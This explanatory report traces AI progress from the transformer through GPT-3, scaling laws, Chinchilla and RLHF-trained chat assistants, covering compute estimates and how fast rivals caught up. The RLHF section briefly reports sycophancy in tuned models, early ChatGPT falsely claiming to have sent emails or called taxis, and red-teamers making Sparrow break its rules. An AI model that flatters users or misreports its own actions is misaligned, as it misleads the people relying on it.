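### How much compute it saved

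Later researchers tried to estimate the transformer's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute an older design would need to perform as well. They measured performance by *loss*, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that actually come next.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to published results from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that pace, the total gain in compute efficiency from 2014 to 2023 was about 22,000-fold. The transformer contributed an estimated 7.2-fold gain, with a wide interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That is 2.8 halvings, or about two years of progress at the average rate, and around 20 percent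 of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

By this account, progress was fairly smooth. The transformer was a big step, but four fifths of the gain came from everything else. The team also tested whether progress sped up after different cut-off dates. It appeared clearly faster after the start of 2017, but cut-offs in 2016 and in later years showed little difference. The team concluded that the evidence for a drastic speed-up was weak.

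Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They began with *ablations*, in which a researcher removes or reverts one part of a system to see how much it contributed. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced its parts with older versions, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

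The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the normalisation step from after each layer to before it. A better method of adjusting the parameters gave 1.67-fold, a newer way of encoding word positions 1.44-fold and a newer activation function 1.17-fold. Changing how the size of the training steps varies over time made less than 5 percent difference. The gains overlapped. Undoing four post-2017 changes together made only a 1.33-fold difference, although their separate effects multiply to 3.55-fold. At this small scale, the total difference between an LSTM and a modern transformer was 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for things the team could not test, such as better data, the total stayed below 100-fold.

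They then checked whether the gains depended on scale. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and fitted a curve to the best loss L that each design reached with compute C:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α, which sets how fast the rest of the loss falls, was 0.067 for LSTMs, 0.089 for a 2017-style transformer and 0.093 for a modern one. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer raised the exponent much more than the changes made to the transformer since 2017.

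The small difference in exponents makes the transformer's advantage grow with compute. If a transformer with compute C and an LSTM with compute C′ reach the same loss, the two curves imply that C′/C grows in proportion to C^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.33. Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore roughly doubles this ratio. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at the compute budgets of 2017 and about 1,300-fold in 2023, assuming a typical budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP for a notable model in 2023.

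The 1,300-fold figure assumes that developers balance model size and training data well, which they learned to do only with the "Chinchilla" correction of 2022. Gundlach and colleagues count that correction separately, leaving 352-fold for the transformer. Since gains multiply, it takes logarithms to work out each one's share of the total:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Base-10 logarithm | Share |
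|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The first two sources make up 88 percent of the total, which is a very lumpy distribution. Hanson had told AI Impacts that an architecture worth a factor of 10 or 100 would change his mind. But these are shares of the 3,360-fold gain the team could account for, and the 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain is 6.5 times as large. If many small improvements supplied the missing factor of 6.5, the transformer's share falls to 59 percent and the combined share of the two large sources falls to 72 percent.

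Small improvements also dominate when scale is held fixed. Gundlach's 2026 follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, uses evidence from a public contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as quickly as possible. The compute needed fell from its 2019 level by a factor of about 1.6 a year, and in the contest's medium-sized division nearly every record beat the previous one by a modest factor. None of the winning techniques clearly became more valuable with scale. Hanson's description of steady, piecemeal progress fits this contest well.

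### Why nobody could see the full gain in 2017

Researchers can't see the full size of an advantage that grows with scale until someone trains at that scale. To observe the 2023 figure directly, a laboratory would have had to train a transformer with more than 500 times the compute of Google's big translation model, then an LSTM with about 1,300 times the compute of that transformer. No one had that much compute in 2017. In a small experiment, the transformer would have looked several times better than an LSTM, which is about as much improvement as a handful of ordinary refinements would give.

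Google therefore could not have known the full value of what it was publishing. If it had kept the design secret, it would still have needed years of growth in compute to get the larger gains, and rivals could have used those years to find something similar. But Gundlach and colleagues conclude that if the best algorithms save more at larger scale, the developers with the most compute gain the most from them, even when everyone can read the same papers.

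The 2023 figures are the least certain in this account. The experiments used at most about 10^17 FLOP, and the estimate extrapolates their curves to budgets about 100,000 times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of the gain. The team also acknowledges that researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap between the two architectures.

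The choice of baseline matters at least as much. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain LSTM with one layer. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI study that found a 61-fold saving over another basic recurrent model, a translator from 2014. But Chen and colleagues found almost no saving in FLOP over an LSTM translator with many layers, attention and the newest training techniques. Part of the 77-fold gain may therefore come from attention, which was three years old by 2017, and from techniques that also work in other designs. The tasks differed too, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether their LSTM would have kept up at larger scale.

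Ho and colleagues arrived at a smaller number partly because their main model assumes that every transformer gets the same percentage reduction in loss, whatever its size. The compute-equivalent gain they estimate therefore barely changes with scale, from 6.6-fold at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2-fold at 10^25. They warned that the real gains might depend on scale. The direct experiments are better evidence that the advantage grows, although its size for modern models remains uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

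### How the design spread

Google published the code along with the paper, in an open library called Tensor2Tensor. In August 2017 Uszkoreit invited readers to download it and train their own transformers with "just a few commands". Google's lead on the English–German benchmark lasted less than seven months. Before the end of the year, a team at the software company Salesforce modified the design and scored 28.9, half a point better than the original.

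Facebook also switched to the transformer. In *Scaling Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Edunov and colleagues (2018) rebuilt it from the published description. Two of them, Michael Auli and David Grangier, had helped create Facebook's competing convolutional model. In June 2018 they matched the accuracy of Google's model after training for under five hours on eight GPUs, compared with about three and a half days on older chips for the original. With 128 GPUs they set records of 29.3 on English–German in 85 minutes and 43.2 on English–French in eight and a half hours. Facebook included its version in an open toolkit, *fairseq* (2019), alongside its LSTM and convolutional models.

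Text generation, the use that made the transformer famous, also started at Google. In *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (January 2018), Liu, Saleh and colleagues trained a model to write the opening of a Wikipedia article from its sources. They dropped the encoder and joined the source text and the article into one long sequence, so the model only had to keep predicting the next word. This *decoder-only* transformer handled inputs of 4,000 word pieces, and 11,000 after further changes, while the version with an encoder failed to learn at 2,000.

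OpenAI, then a small research laboratory in San Francisco, applied that design to text in general. In June 2018 Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described the model now known as GPT-1 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They trained a 12-layer decoder-only transformer to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books, then briefly on each of a range of language tests. Other groups had tried this two-stage method with LSTMs. GPT-1 set records on 9 of 12 tests and scored 72.8 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, where the previous best was 68.9. Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators, was among the GPT-1 paper's four authors, none of whom had worked on the transformer paper.

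OpenAI's lead on GLUE lasted four months. In October 2018, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presented a Google model that used the context on both sides of a word, while GPT-1 used only the words before it. BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, 7.7 points above GPT-1, and set records on eleven tasks. However, it could not easily write text, because it relied partly on later words, which do not exist yet when text is being written.

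Google released BERT's trained parameters, and researchers elsewhere built on them. In July 2019 *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019), a study from Facebook and the University of Washington, examined BERT's training procedure and found that Google had trained the model far too little. With more training and better settings, the same basic design could match or beat every model published since BERT. Facebook released its models and code too. Researchers had taken nine months to replicate BERT and improve it through careful work on details.

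### The patent and the inventors

Google filed for a patent on the transformer in May 2017, shortly before the paper appeared, and the United States granted it in October 2019. By then, Facebook, OpenAI and many others had been building transformers for more than a year. Google is not known to have sued any of them over the patent. Because a patent requires its owner to publish the method, this one could have delayed rivals only if Google had enforced it.

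The inventors also left Google, but most left too late for their departures to explain how the design spread. Illia Polosukhin had left by the time the paper came out, and Aidan Gomez, an intern from the University of Toronto, co-founded the language-model company Cohere in 2019. Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI in 2021, three years after GPT-1. Noam Shazeer left the same year to start the chatbot company Character.AI, and by the end of 2023 the other four had also moved to new companies. In 2024 Google made a deal with Character.AI, reportedly worth $2.7 billion, that brought Shazeer back.

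The transformer was among the largest advances in deep learning, and Google published it immediately, so its history cannot show how long a company could have kept such a design to itself. It does show that the company that invents a design may not be the first to exploit it. Google had the inventors, the chips and an early decoder-only model, but OpenAI was the first to make that kind of model much larger and train it on text of every kind. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-1.

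## GPT-3 and scaling, 2020 to 2022

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI presented in a paper on 28 May 2020. Its design was almost the same as GPT-2's, but it had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many. The novelty was that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on a very large version of a known method before anyone had shown that the results would justify the expense. OpenAI also released less than the creators of AlexNet and the transformer had. It published a detailed paper but neither the training code nor the trained parameters, and outsiders could use the model only through the company's online service.

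### The 2020 scaling law

OpenAI had a reason to expect the bet to work. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported on transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Their loss fell along a smooth curve as compute increased. If developers choose the model size and the amount of text well, the curve is

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

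Here L is the loss and C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The constant C₀ is 3.1 × 10^8.

With one petaflop/s-day of compute, the formula gives a loss of 2.66. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, an 11 percent drop to 2.37. Another tenfold increase lowers it to 2.11. At a loss of L, the model gives the correct next *token* (a word or piece of a word) a probability of roughly e^(−L), so the three losses correspond to about 7, 9 and 12 percent. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

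These gains were small for the money spent, but they were predictable. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A transformer with 6 wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. At least some of the details that Hanson thinks good systems depend on mattered far less than total size.

Nobody knew how far the scaling curve would continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local descriptions of data, because the slope can change outside the tested range. Kaplan and colleagues expected their equations to fail at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten.

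### What OpenAI bought

A simple formula gives a good estimate of the compute needed to train a model like GPT-3:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: one multiplication and one addition to process the token, and about four more operations to work out how to adjust the parameter. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so it needed about 6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9), or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), gives 3.14 × 10^23, which is 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Google's largest T5 model, released in 2019, had used about a tenth as much.

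GPT-3's loss was very close to the trend from smaller models. Measured by compute-equivalent gain, it was hardly an advance, since GPT-2's method would have needed about the same compute to do as well. Its apparent leap, like AlphaGo's, came largely from a decision to spend more.

### Few-shot learning

It was hard to tell from the loss what GPT-3 could do. Developers had usually adapted a language model to a new task by *fine-tuning* it, which meant training it further on thousands of examples. With GPT-3, a user could instead put a few worked examples in the model's input, without changing its parameters. For example, if the input lists several English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the most likely continuation is that word's French translation. Brown and colleagues called this *few-shot learning* and typically supplied 10 to 100 examples.

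GPT-2 had shown only traces of this ability. On the Natural Questions test, it answered 4 percent of the questions correctly, while GPT-3 answered 30 percent correctly when given examples in its prompt. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that specialists at a workshop found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more training data.

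Arithmetic improved most abruptly. OpenAI trained eight models of different sizes. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of two-digit additions and less than 10 percent of three-digit ones. GPT-3, the largest, solved 100 percent of the two-digit additions and 80 percent of the three-digit ones. A search of the training text found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit additions, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the sums. Its ability jumped even though loss, a measure of prediction error, fell smoothly as the models grew. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that this could happen.

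GPT-3's results on other tests were mixed. On the trivia test TriviaQA, it scored 71 percent, ahead of a fine-tuned system that could look things up in 21 million documents. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it scored 72, against 89 for the best fine-tuned model. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Given these scores, a rival laboratory could reasonably have doubted that the expense was worthwhile.

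### When others caught up

The most detailed account of what happened next is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier completed in late 2022. Cottier wrote nine case studies, including one of GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. Seven of the nine models were "GPT-3-like", meaning they predicted the next token, used all their parameters for every token and took at least 10^23 FLOP to train. A wider search up to September 2022 found 13 such models.

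The table below lists the main models announced after GPT-3. Its last column mostly follows Cottier's judgements, many of which rest on indirect evidence such as training compute.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Announced | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners, China | 207 billion | April 2021 | Weaker |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | 204 billion | May 2021 | Unclear |
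| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | 178 billion | August 2021 | Similar |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | 245 billion | October 2021 | Probably similar, in Chinese |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia, US | 530 billion | October 2021 | Probably better |
| Gopher | DeepMind, UK | 280 billion | December 2021 | Better |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, China | 260 billion | December 2021 | Probably similar, in Chinese |
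| PaLM | Google, US | 540 billion | April 2022 | Much better |
| OPT-175B | Meta, US | 175 billion | May 2022 | Weaker |
| BLOOM | BigScience, international | 176 billion | July 2022 | Weaker |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University, China | 130 billion | August 2022 | Probably better |

Parameter counts are a poor guide to quality. PanGu-α was larger than GPT-3 but trained on only about 40 billion tokens, so by the formula above it used a sixth as much compute. Two estimates of HyperCLOVA's training compute differ by a factor of more than ten, and Cottier gave it a 50 percent chance of having matched GPT-3.

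The order of announcements also hides which lab caught up first. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, about seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but published nothing about it for another year. Gopher beat the best earlier results on 100 of the 124 tasks DeepMind could compare. OpenAI's lead therefore lasted about seven months, but it looked longer to the public, which saw no clear match until well into 2021 because DeepMind had kept Gopher secret.

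Some of the study's dates appear to conflict. Cottier writes that other groups produced GPT-3-like models "as early as May 2021", although Gopher was finished in 2020. Naver announced HyperCLOVA in May 2021, which makes that the date of the first announcement rather than the first model. His two headline figures, 7 months for a better model and 23 for a replication, also use different endpoints. He counts to the end of training for Gopher but to publication for Meta's OPT-175B, which had finished training about four months earlier. Gopher took about 7 months to the end of training and about 18 to publication, while OPT-175B took about 19 and 23.

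OpenAI also had GPT-3 before announcing it. Cottier's best guess is that training ended in October 2019, which would mean OpenAI had the model about seven months before publishing and would put Gopher fourteen months behind. He thinks OpenAI could have published four months sooner, and that it waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

### Meta's replication

Meta set out to replicate GPT-3 and give other researchers access to the result. Rethink Priorities compared the resources that the two projects used:

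| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million (90% interval: 5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Better chips account for most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, which can do up to 125 trillion operations a second, and got about 21 percent of that speed in practice. Meta used the newer A100, which can do up to 312 trillion, and got about 47 percent. At those rates, training GPT-3 would take about 3.3 million GPU-hours on V100s or 0.6 million on A100s, and the hourly price of the two chips was similar. Meta also had OpenAI's published settings and Megatron-LM, free software from Nvidia for training a model across many GPUs.

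Meta's OPT-175B was a doubtful replication of GPT-3. Cottier counted a replication as successful if its benchmark scores were within 2 percent of the original's, and OPT-175B only just qualified. Many people who tried both models found OPT much worse. In January 2023 Cottier added a note that OPT was very likely significantly less capable overall, and he later said he probably would not have called it a successful replication if he had started the project then. By that stricter standard, no group had publicly replicated GPT-3 after two years, though several had surpassed it.

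Meta released OPT's parameters only to researchers who applied. BLOOM, released in July 2022, about 26 months after GPT-3, was the first model of GPT-3's size and type that anyone could download without applying. A large group of academic and industry researchers, led by the company Hugging Face, built it, and French state agencies contributed computing time worth about €3 million. The study describes GLM-130B as freely available in one place but as requiring approval in others. The more detailed passage mentions an application form that was still in use in October 2022.

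### What held the followers back

Compute was the main obstacle for most groups, followed by skilled people. Cottier estimated that a typical project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, excluding the cost of finding good staff. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3 would have cost only about $660,000. He was 85 percent confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model came from a machine-learning company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership that included one.

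Money and skill could partly substitute for each other. Cottier thought that with $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3, because the team would have needed efficient code, cheap hardware and almost no failed runs. With $10 million, four people with two years' combined experience of training models above a billion parameters might have managed it.

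Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data, but according to Rethink Priorities they lacked the belief that scaling would be worthwhile. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, told Cottier that laboratories like Google "clearly had the resources" even before OpenAI, but that she did not know whether a model like GPT-3 would have been a priority. Google finished PaLM about 18 months after the GPT-3 paper. DeepMind was quicker because it was already interested in scaling. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, said that work on larger language models began soon after he arrived and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

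The most valuable thing OpenAI knew was that the bet on scaling had worked, and it gave that away by announcing the result. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest factor that sped up the followers, ahead of donated compute and free software. Much of that publicity came after the paper appeared, once people began posting what they had done with OpenAI's service. By comparison, he estimated that OpenAI's published training settings reduced the compute a replicator needed by about 8 percent.

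Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published neither paper, another group would have discovered either the scaling law or a model as good as GPT-3 in about six months, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months. DeepMind needed longer than that to build such a model even with both papers available, so the estimate is more plausible for the scaling law, which a rival could have found before training a huge model. Cottier gave the same figure and interval for how much knowledge of GPT-3 sped up DeepMind and Google. If the speedup was six months, secrecy would have delayed Gopher to about the middle of 2021 and given OpenAI a lead of about 13 months.

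Cottier also estimated that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than the field expected. He averaged three methods that gave about 2, 12 and 25 months, so the figure is little more than an informed guess. He warned that many of his numbers are uncertain by a factor of ten and that his conclusions often rest on intuition. His ordering of the obstacles is better supported than the exact number of months.

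### EleutherAI stops at 20 billion

EleutherAI, a collective of mostly volunteer researchers, formed to replicate GPT-3 and release it to everyone. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters and was clearly weaker than GPT-3. The study gives two figures for the model's training compute, 5.0 × 10^22 and 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP, both less than a third of GPT-3's.

The members blamed a shortage of compute. Sid Black, who did most of the work on the model, said the group would probably have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave, the cloud company that lent it GPUs for free, had offered more of them. Black put his confidence in this at 40 to 50 percent after reading a draft in which Cottier expressed doubts. Stella Biderman, another leading contributor, said the group could not do as much testing as it wanted. She said it had trained several smaller models before, made its best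 guess at the settings and "probably got a bit lucky".

EleutherAI was also short of skill and time. Most contributors worked far less than full time, and Cottier estimated that OpenAI's training code would have saved them about two months, compared with only two weeks for Meta. Meta, though richer, trained OPT partly on text from the Pile, a dataset that EleutherAI's members had assembled without funding.

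### Chinchilla corrects the recipe

OpenAI's advice on scaling contained a mistake, which most of its followers copied. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending extra compute mainly on larger models. They said that a developer with ten times the compute should make a model about five times as large but train it on only twice as many tokens. OpenAI accordingly trained GPT-3 on 1.7 tokens per parameter. The ratio was the same for Jurassic-1 Jumbo, 1.1 for Gopher and 0.5 for Megatron-Turing NLG.

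In March 2022 DeepMind showed that these models were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best balance between model size and training text in three ways, and each time found that the two should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, both should be a little over three times as large.

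They traced the error partly to the training schedule. Adjustments to a model's parameters normally shrink as a run nears its planned end. Kaplan and colleagues used one fixed schedule for all their models and measured some losses partway through, before the fine adjustments. A run planned to stop at that point would have reached a lower loss. Short runs therefore looked worse than they were, which led Kaplan and colleagues to overestimate the best amount of text for small compute budgets and underestimate how fast it should grow with the budget. Many of the OpenAI models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

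To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It beat Gopher, GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it scored 67.5 percent, more than seven points above Gopher. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) later found errors in DeepMind's third method of estimation, but its corrected estimates agreed with those from the other two methods.

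DeepMind's new rule made GPT-3 much easier to match. Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, should reach GPT-3's loss with a third of GPT-3's compute. EleutherAI had trained a larger model than that a few weeks before DeepMind's paper came out, but on far too little text. Gundlach and colleagues count the discovery as the second-largest gain in their accounting. DeepMind, a follower, made it less than two years after GPT-3 and published it, so OpenAI could use it too.

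### The founding of Anthropic

Employees who left OpenAI took their knowledge with them, even though the company could withhold its code and trained parameters. In 2021 a group of them founded Anthropic, a competing AI laboratory. At least six of the founders had worked on GPT-3. Dario Amodei had led the research, Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann were the first two names on the paper, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had led the work on the scaling law, and Jack Clark had led the analysis of GPT-3's social effects. Three of the four people who had run the main training experiments were now at Anthropic.

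Within about a year of the GPT-3 paper, Anthropic's founders had taken practical knowledge that OpenAI left out of it to a new company. They did not have to work out from the paper how to train such a model or wonder whether scaling would work, though they still had to raise money for compute. By December 2021 Anthropic's researchers had described language models of up to 52 billion parameters. AlexNet's case was different because its method was already public when Google hired its creators.

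### Seven months for the rich, two years for the rest

How quickly other laboratories caught up with GPT-3 depended on their resources and priorities. DeepMind, which had money, chips and experienced staff, took about seven months, and Google could probably have been as quick if it had made the work a higher priority. OpenAI was ahead of rich laboratories mostly because it bet on scaling first, and its lead over them ended soon after they saw the result.

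Groups without their own large computing clusters waited about two years, and then mostly got access because Meta, Hugging Face and the French state paid for the training. EleutherAI had the published method and capable people, but still fell short. The seven months matter more for whether one project can leave all others far behind, because a project's lead lasts only until its strongest rival catches up. The two-year gap matters because it meant that a few well-funded organisations could train the most capable language models, while nearly everyone else had to use what those organisations chose to offer.

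## Chat assistants trained on human feedback, 2022 to 2024

A chat assistant is a language model trained further to answer questions and follow instructions instead of just continuing a text. OpenAI brought such assistants to the general public when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI had trained it using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Anthropic and DeepMind had already built assistants in much the same way, so OpenAI had little or no lead in the technique. It had a longer lead with GPT-4, a much more capable model that its strongest rivals took nine months to a year to match. ChatGPT attracted far more users than any other assistant and still had the most in late 2026.

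### How RLHF works

A model like GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, which is often not what the user wants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments, while a model of the same size trained with RLHF wrote the story. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, said in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, that a model trained only to predict web text can imitate any kind of page, and that further training narrows it to one character, a helpful assistant.

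Ouyang's team at OpenAI called its tuned models InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing example answers. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate their answers to about 13,000 prompts.

The contractors then compared answers that the models had written. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs in which one answer is better than the other. OpenAI used the pairs to train a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and gives a single number r, which should be higher for answers that people like more. The loss for each pair is

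loss = −log σ(r(better) − r(worse))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the better answer a score of 2 and the worse one a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73 percent chance that a person would prefer the better answer. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training lowers the loss by raising the scores of better answers relative to those of worse ones.

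In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so a limited number of human judgements can guide a great deal of training. The full reward includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

R = r − β log(p_tuned/p_start)

The two p's are the probabilities that the tuned model and the starting model give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the tuned model is 100 times as likely as the starting model to give some answer, that answer loses 0.1 × log 100, or 0.46 points. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the model from settling on one type of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those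 the reward model has learned to judge.

A model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can only be as good as the human judgements used to train it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), RLHF is still the main way to fine-tune AI models, and it sometimes produces models that pander to their users, a fault known as *sycophancy*.

### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

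RLHF for large neural networks began as a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, two laboratories that later competed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which showed better behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback. People had to judge less than 1 percent of what the programs did. The basic approach was at least five years old, and the team described its main contribution as making it work with deep networks and on much harder tasks.

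Stiennon's team at OpenAI applied the method to summarizing Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from the team's tuned model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to human-written ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 percent. The tuned models wrote longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered their scores by only about five points. OpenAI published nearly 65,000 of the human comparisons, so other researchers could train reward models on them.

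InstructGPT extended the method from one task to almost anything a customer might type. In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. People preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, or 71 percent when GPT-3 had examples. In tasks such as summarising a supplied text, the InstructGPT models made up information in 21 percent of answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The final training of the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2 percent of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

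Judged by the contractors' preferences, human feedback improved the model more than a hundredfold increase in size did. A gain that large is the kind of evidence Hanson said would change his mind. The gain was much smaller on tests of knowledge and ability. RLHF at first made GPT-3 worse at several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training. In OpenAI's later tests on a range of exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7 percent before RLHF and 74.0 percent after.

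Human feedback mostly made existing abilities easier to use, sometimes with little data. Schulman told Patel that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi. He said about 30 examples of the model explaining that it could not do such things corrected this, even for abilities the examples did not mention.

OpenAI had one asset that was hard to copy, the prompts its customers had typed. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions. People preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78 percent of the time and to the T0 version 79 percent of the time. The public collections consisted largely of tasks a program can grade, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up only about 18 percent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57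 percent.

### Rival assistants before ChatGPT

In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for its customers, who had been able to try earlier versions for more than a year. The earlier versions that Ouyang and colleagues describe had learned only from example answers, without reinforcement learning. In April, one month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic described a comparable assistant, tuned from a model with 52 billion parameters, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Raters held open-ended conversations with it and chose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help, while others tried to provoke harmful replies. InstructGPT's training had not included such attempts. Anthropic updated its models with new feedback about once a week. Raters preferred the best version's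 answers to those of professional writers about 57 percent of the time, although the team warned against reading much into that figure.

The gap was short because researchers moved between labs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had helped write the 2017 and 2020 papers on human feedback while he was at OpenAI, and his co-founder Tom Brown was also an author of the 2017 paper. Jan Leike, who worked at DeepMind in 2017, had moved to OpenAI and was one of the leaders of its InstructGPT team by 2022. Anthropic also made copying easier by publishing its data on helpfulness.

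DeepMind followed in September 2022 with Sparrow, which was built from the company's Chinchilla model and described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022). Raters judged it against 23 rules, such as a ban on claiming to have feelings. Sparrow could also search Google and show its evidence, which supported its answers to factual questions 78 percent of the time. When people tried to make it break a rule, they succeeded in 8 percent of conversations. The team said the rules needed substantial work before real-world use, and DeepMind did not release Sparrow to the public. Google's own conversational model, LaMDA, had learned from human ratings without reinforcement learning.

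Anthropic also had a product close to ready. Billy Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic*, a TIME profile, that the company finished training its first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022. Amodei held it back for more safety testing, partly because he feared starting a race. About three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. The story of the unreleased Claude comes from Anthropic itself, but the company's April paper is public proof that it had the method.

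### ChatGPT and its followers

ChatGPT was a small technical step beyond InstructGPT. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) said it had used the same methods for both, with slight differences in how it collected data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The underlying model came from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022. The bigger change was that anyone could talk to the model for free on a web page.

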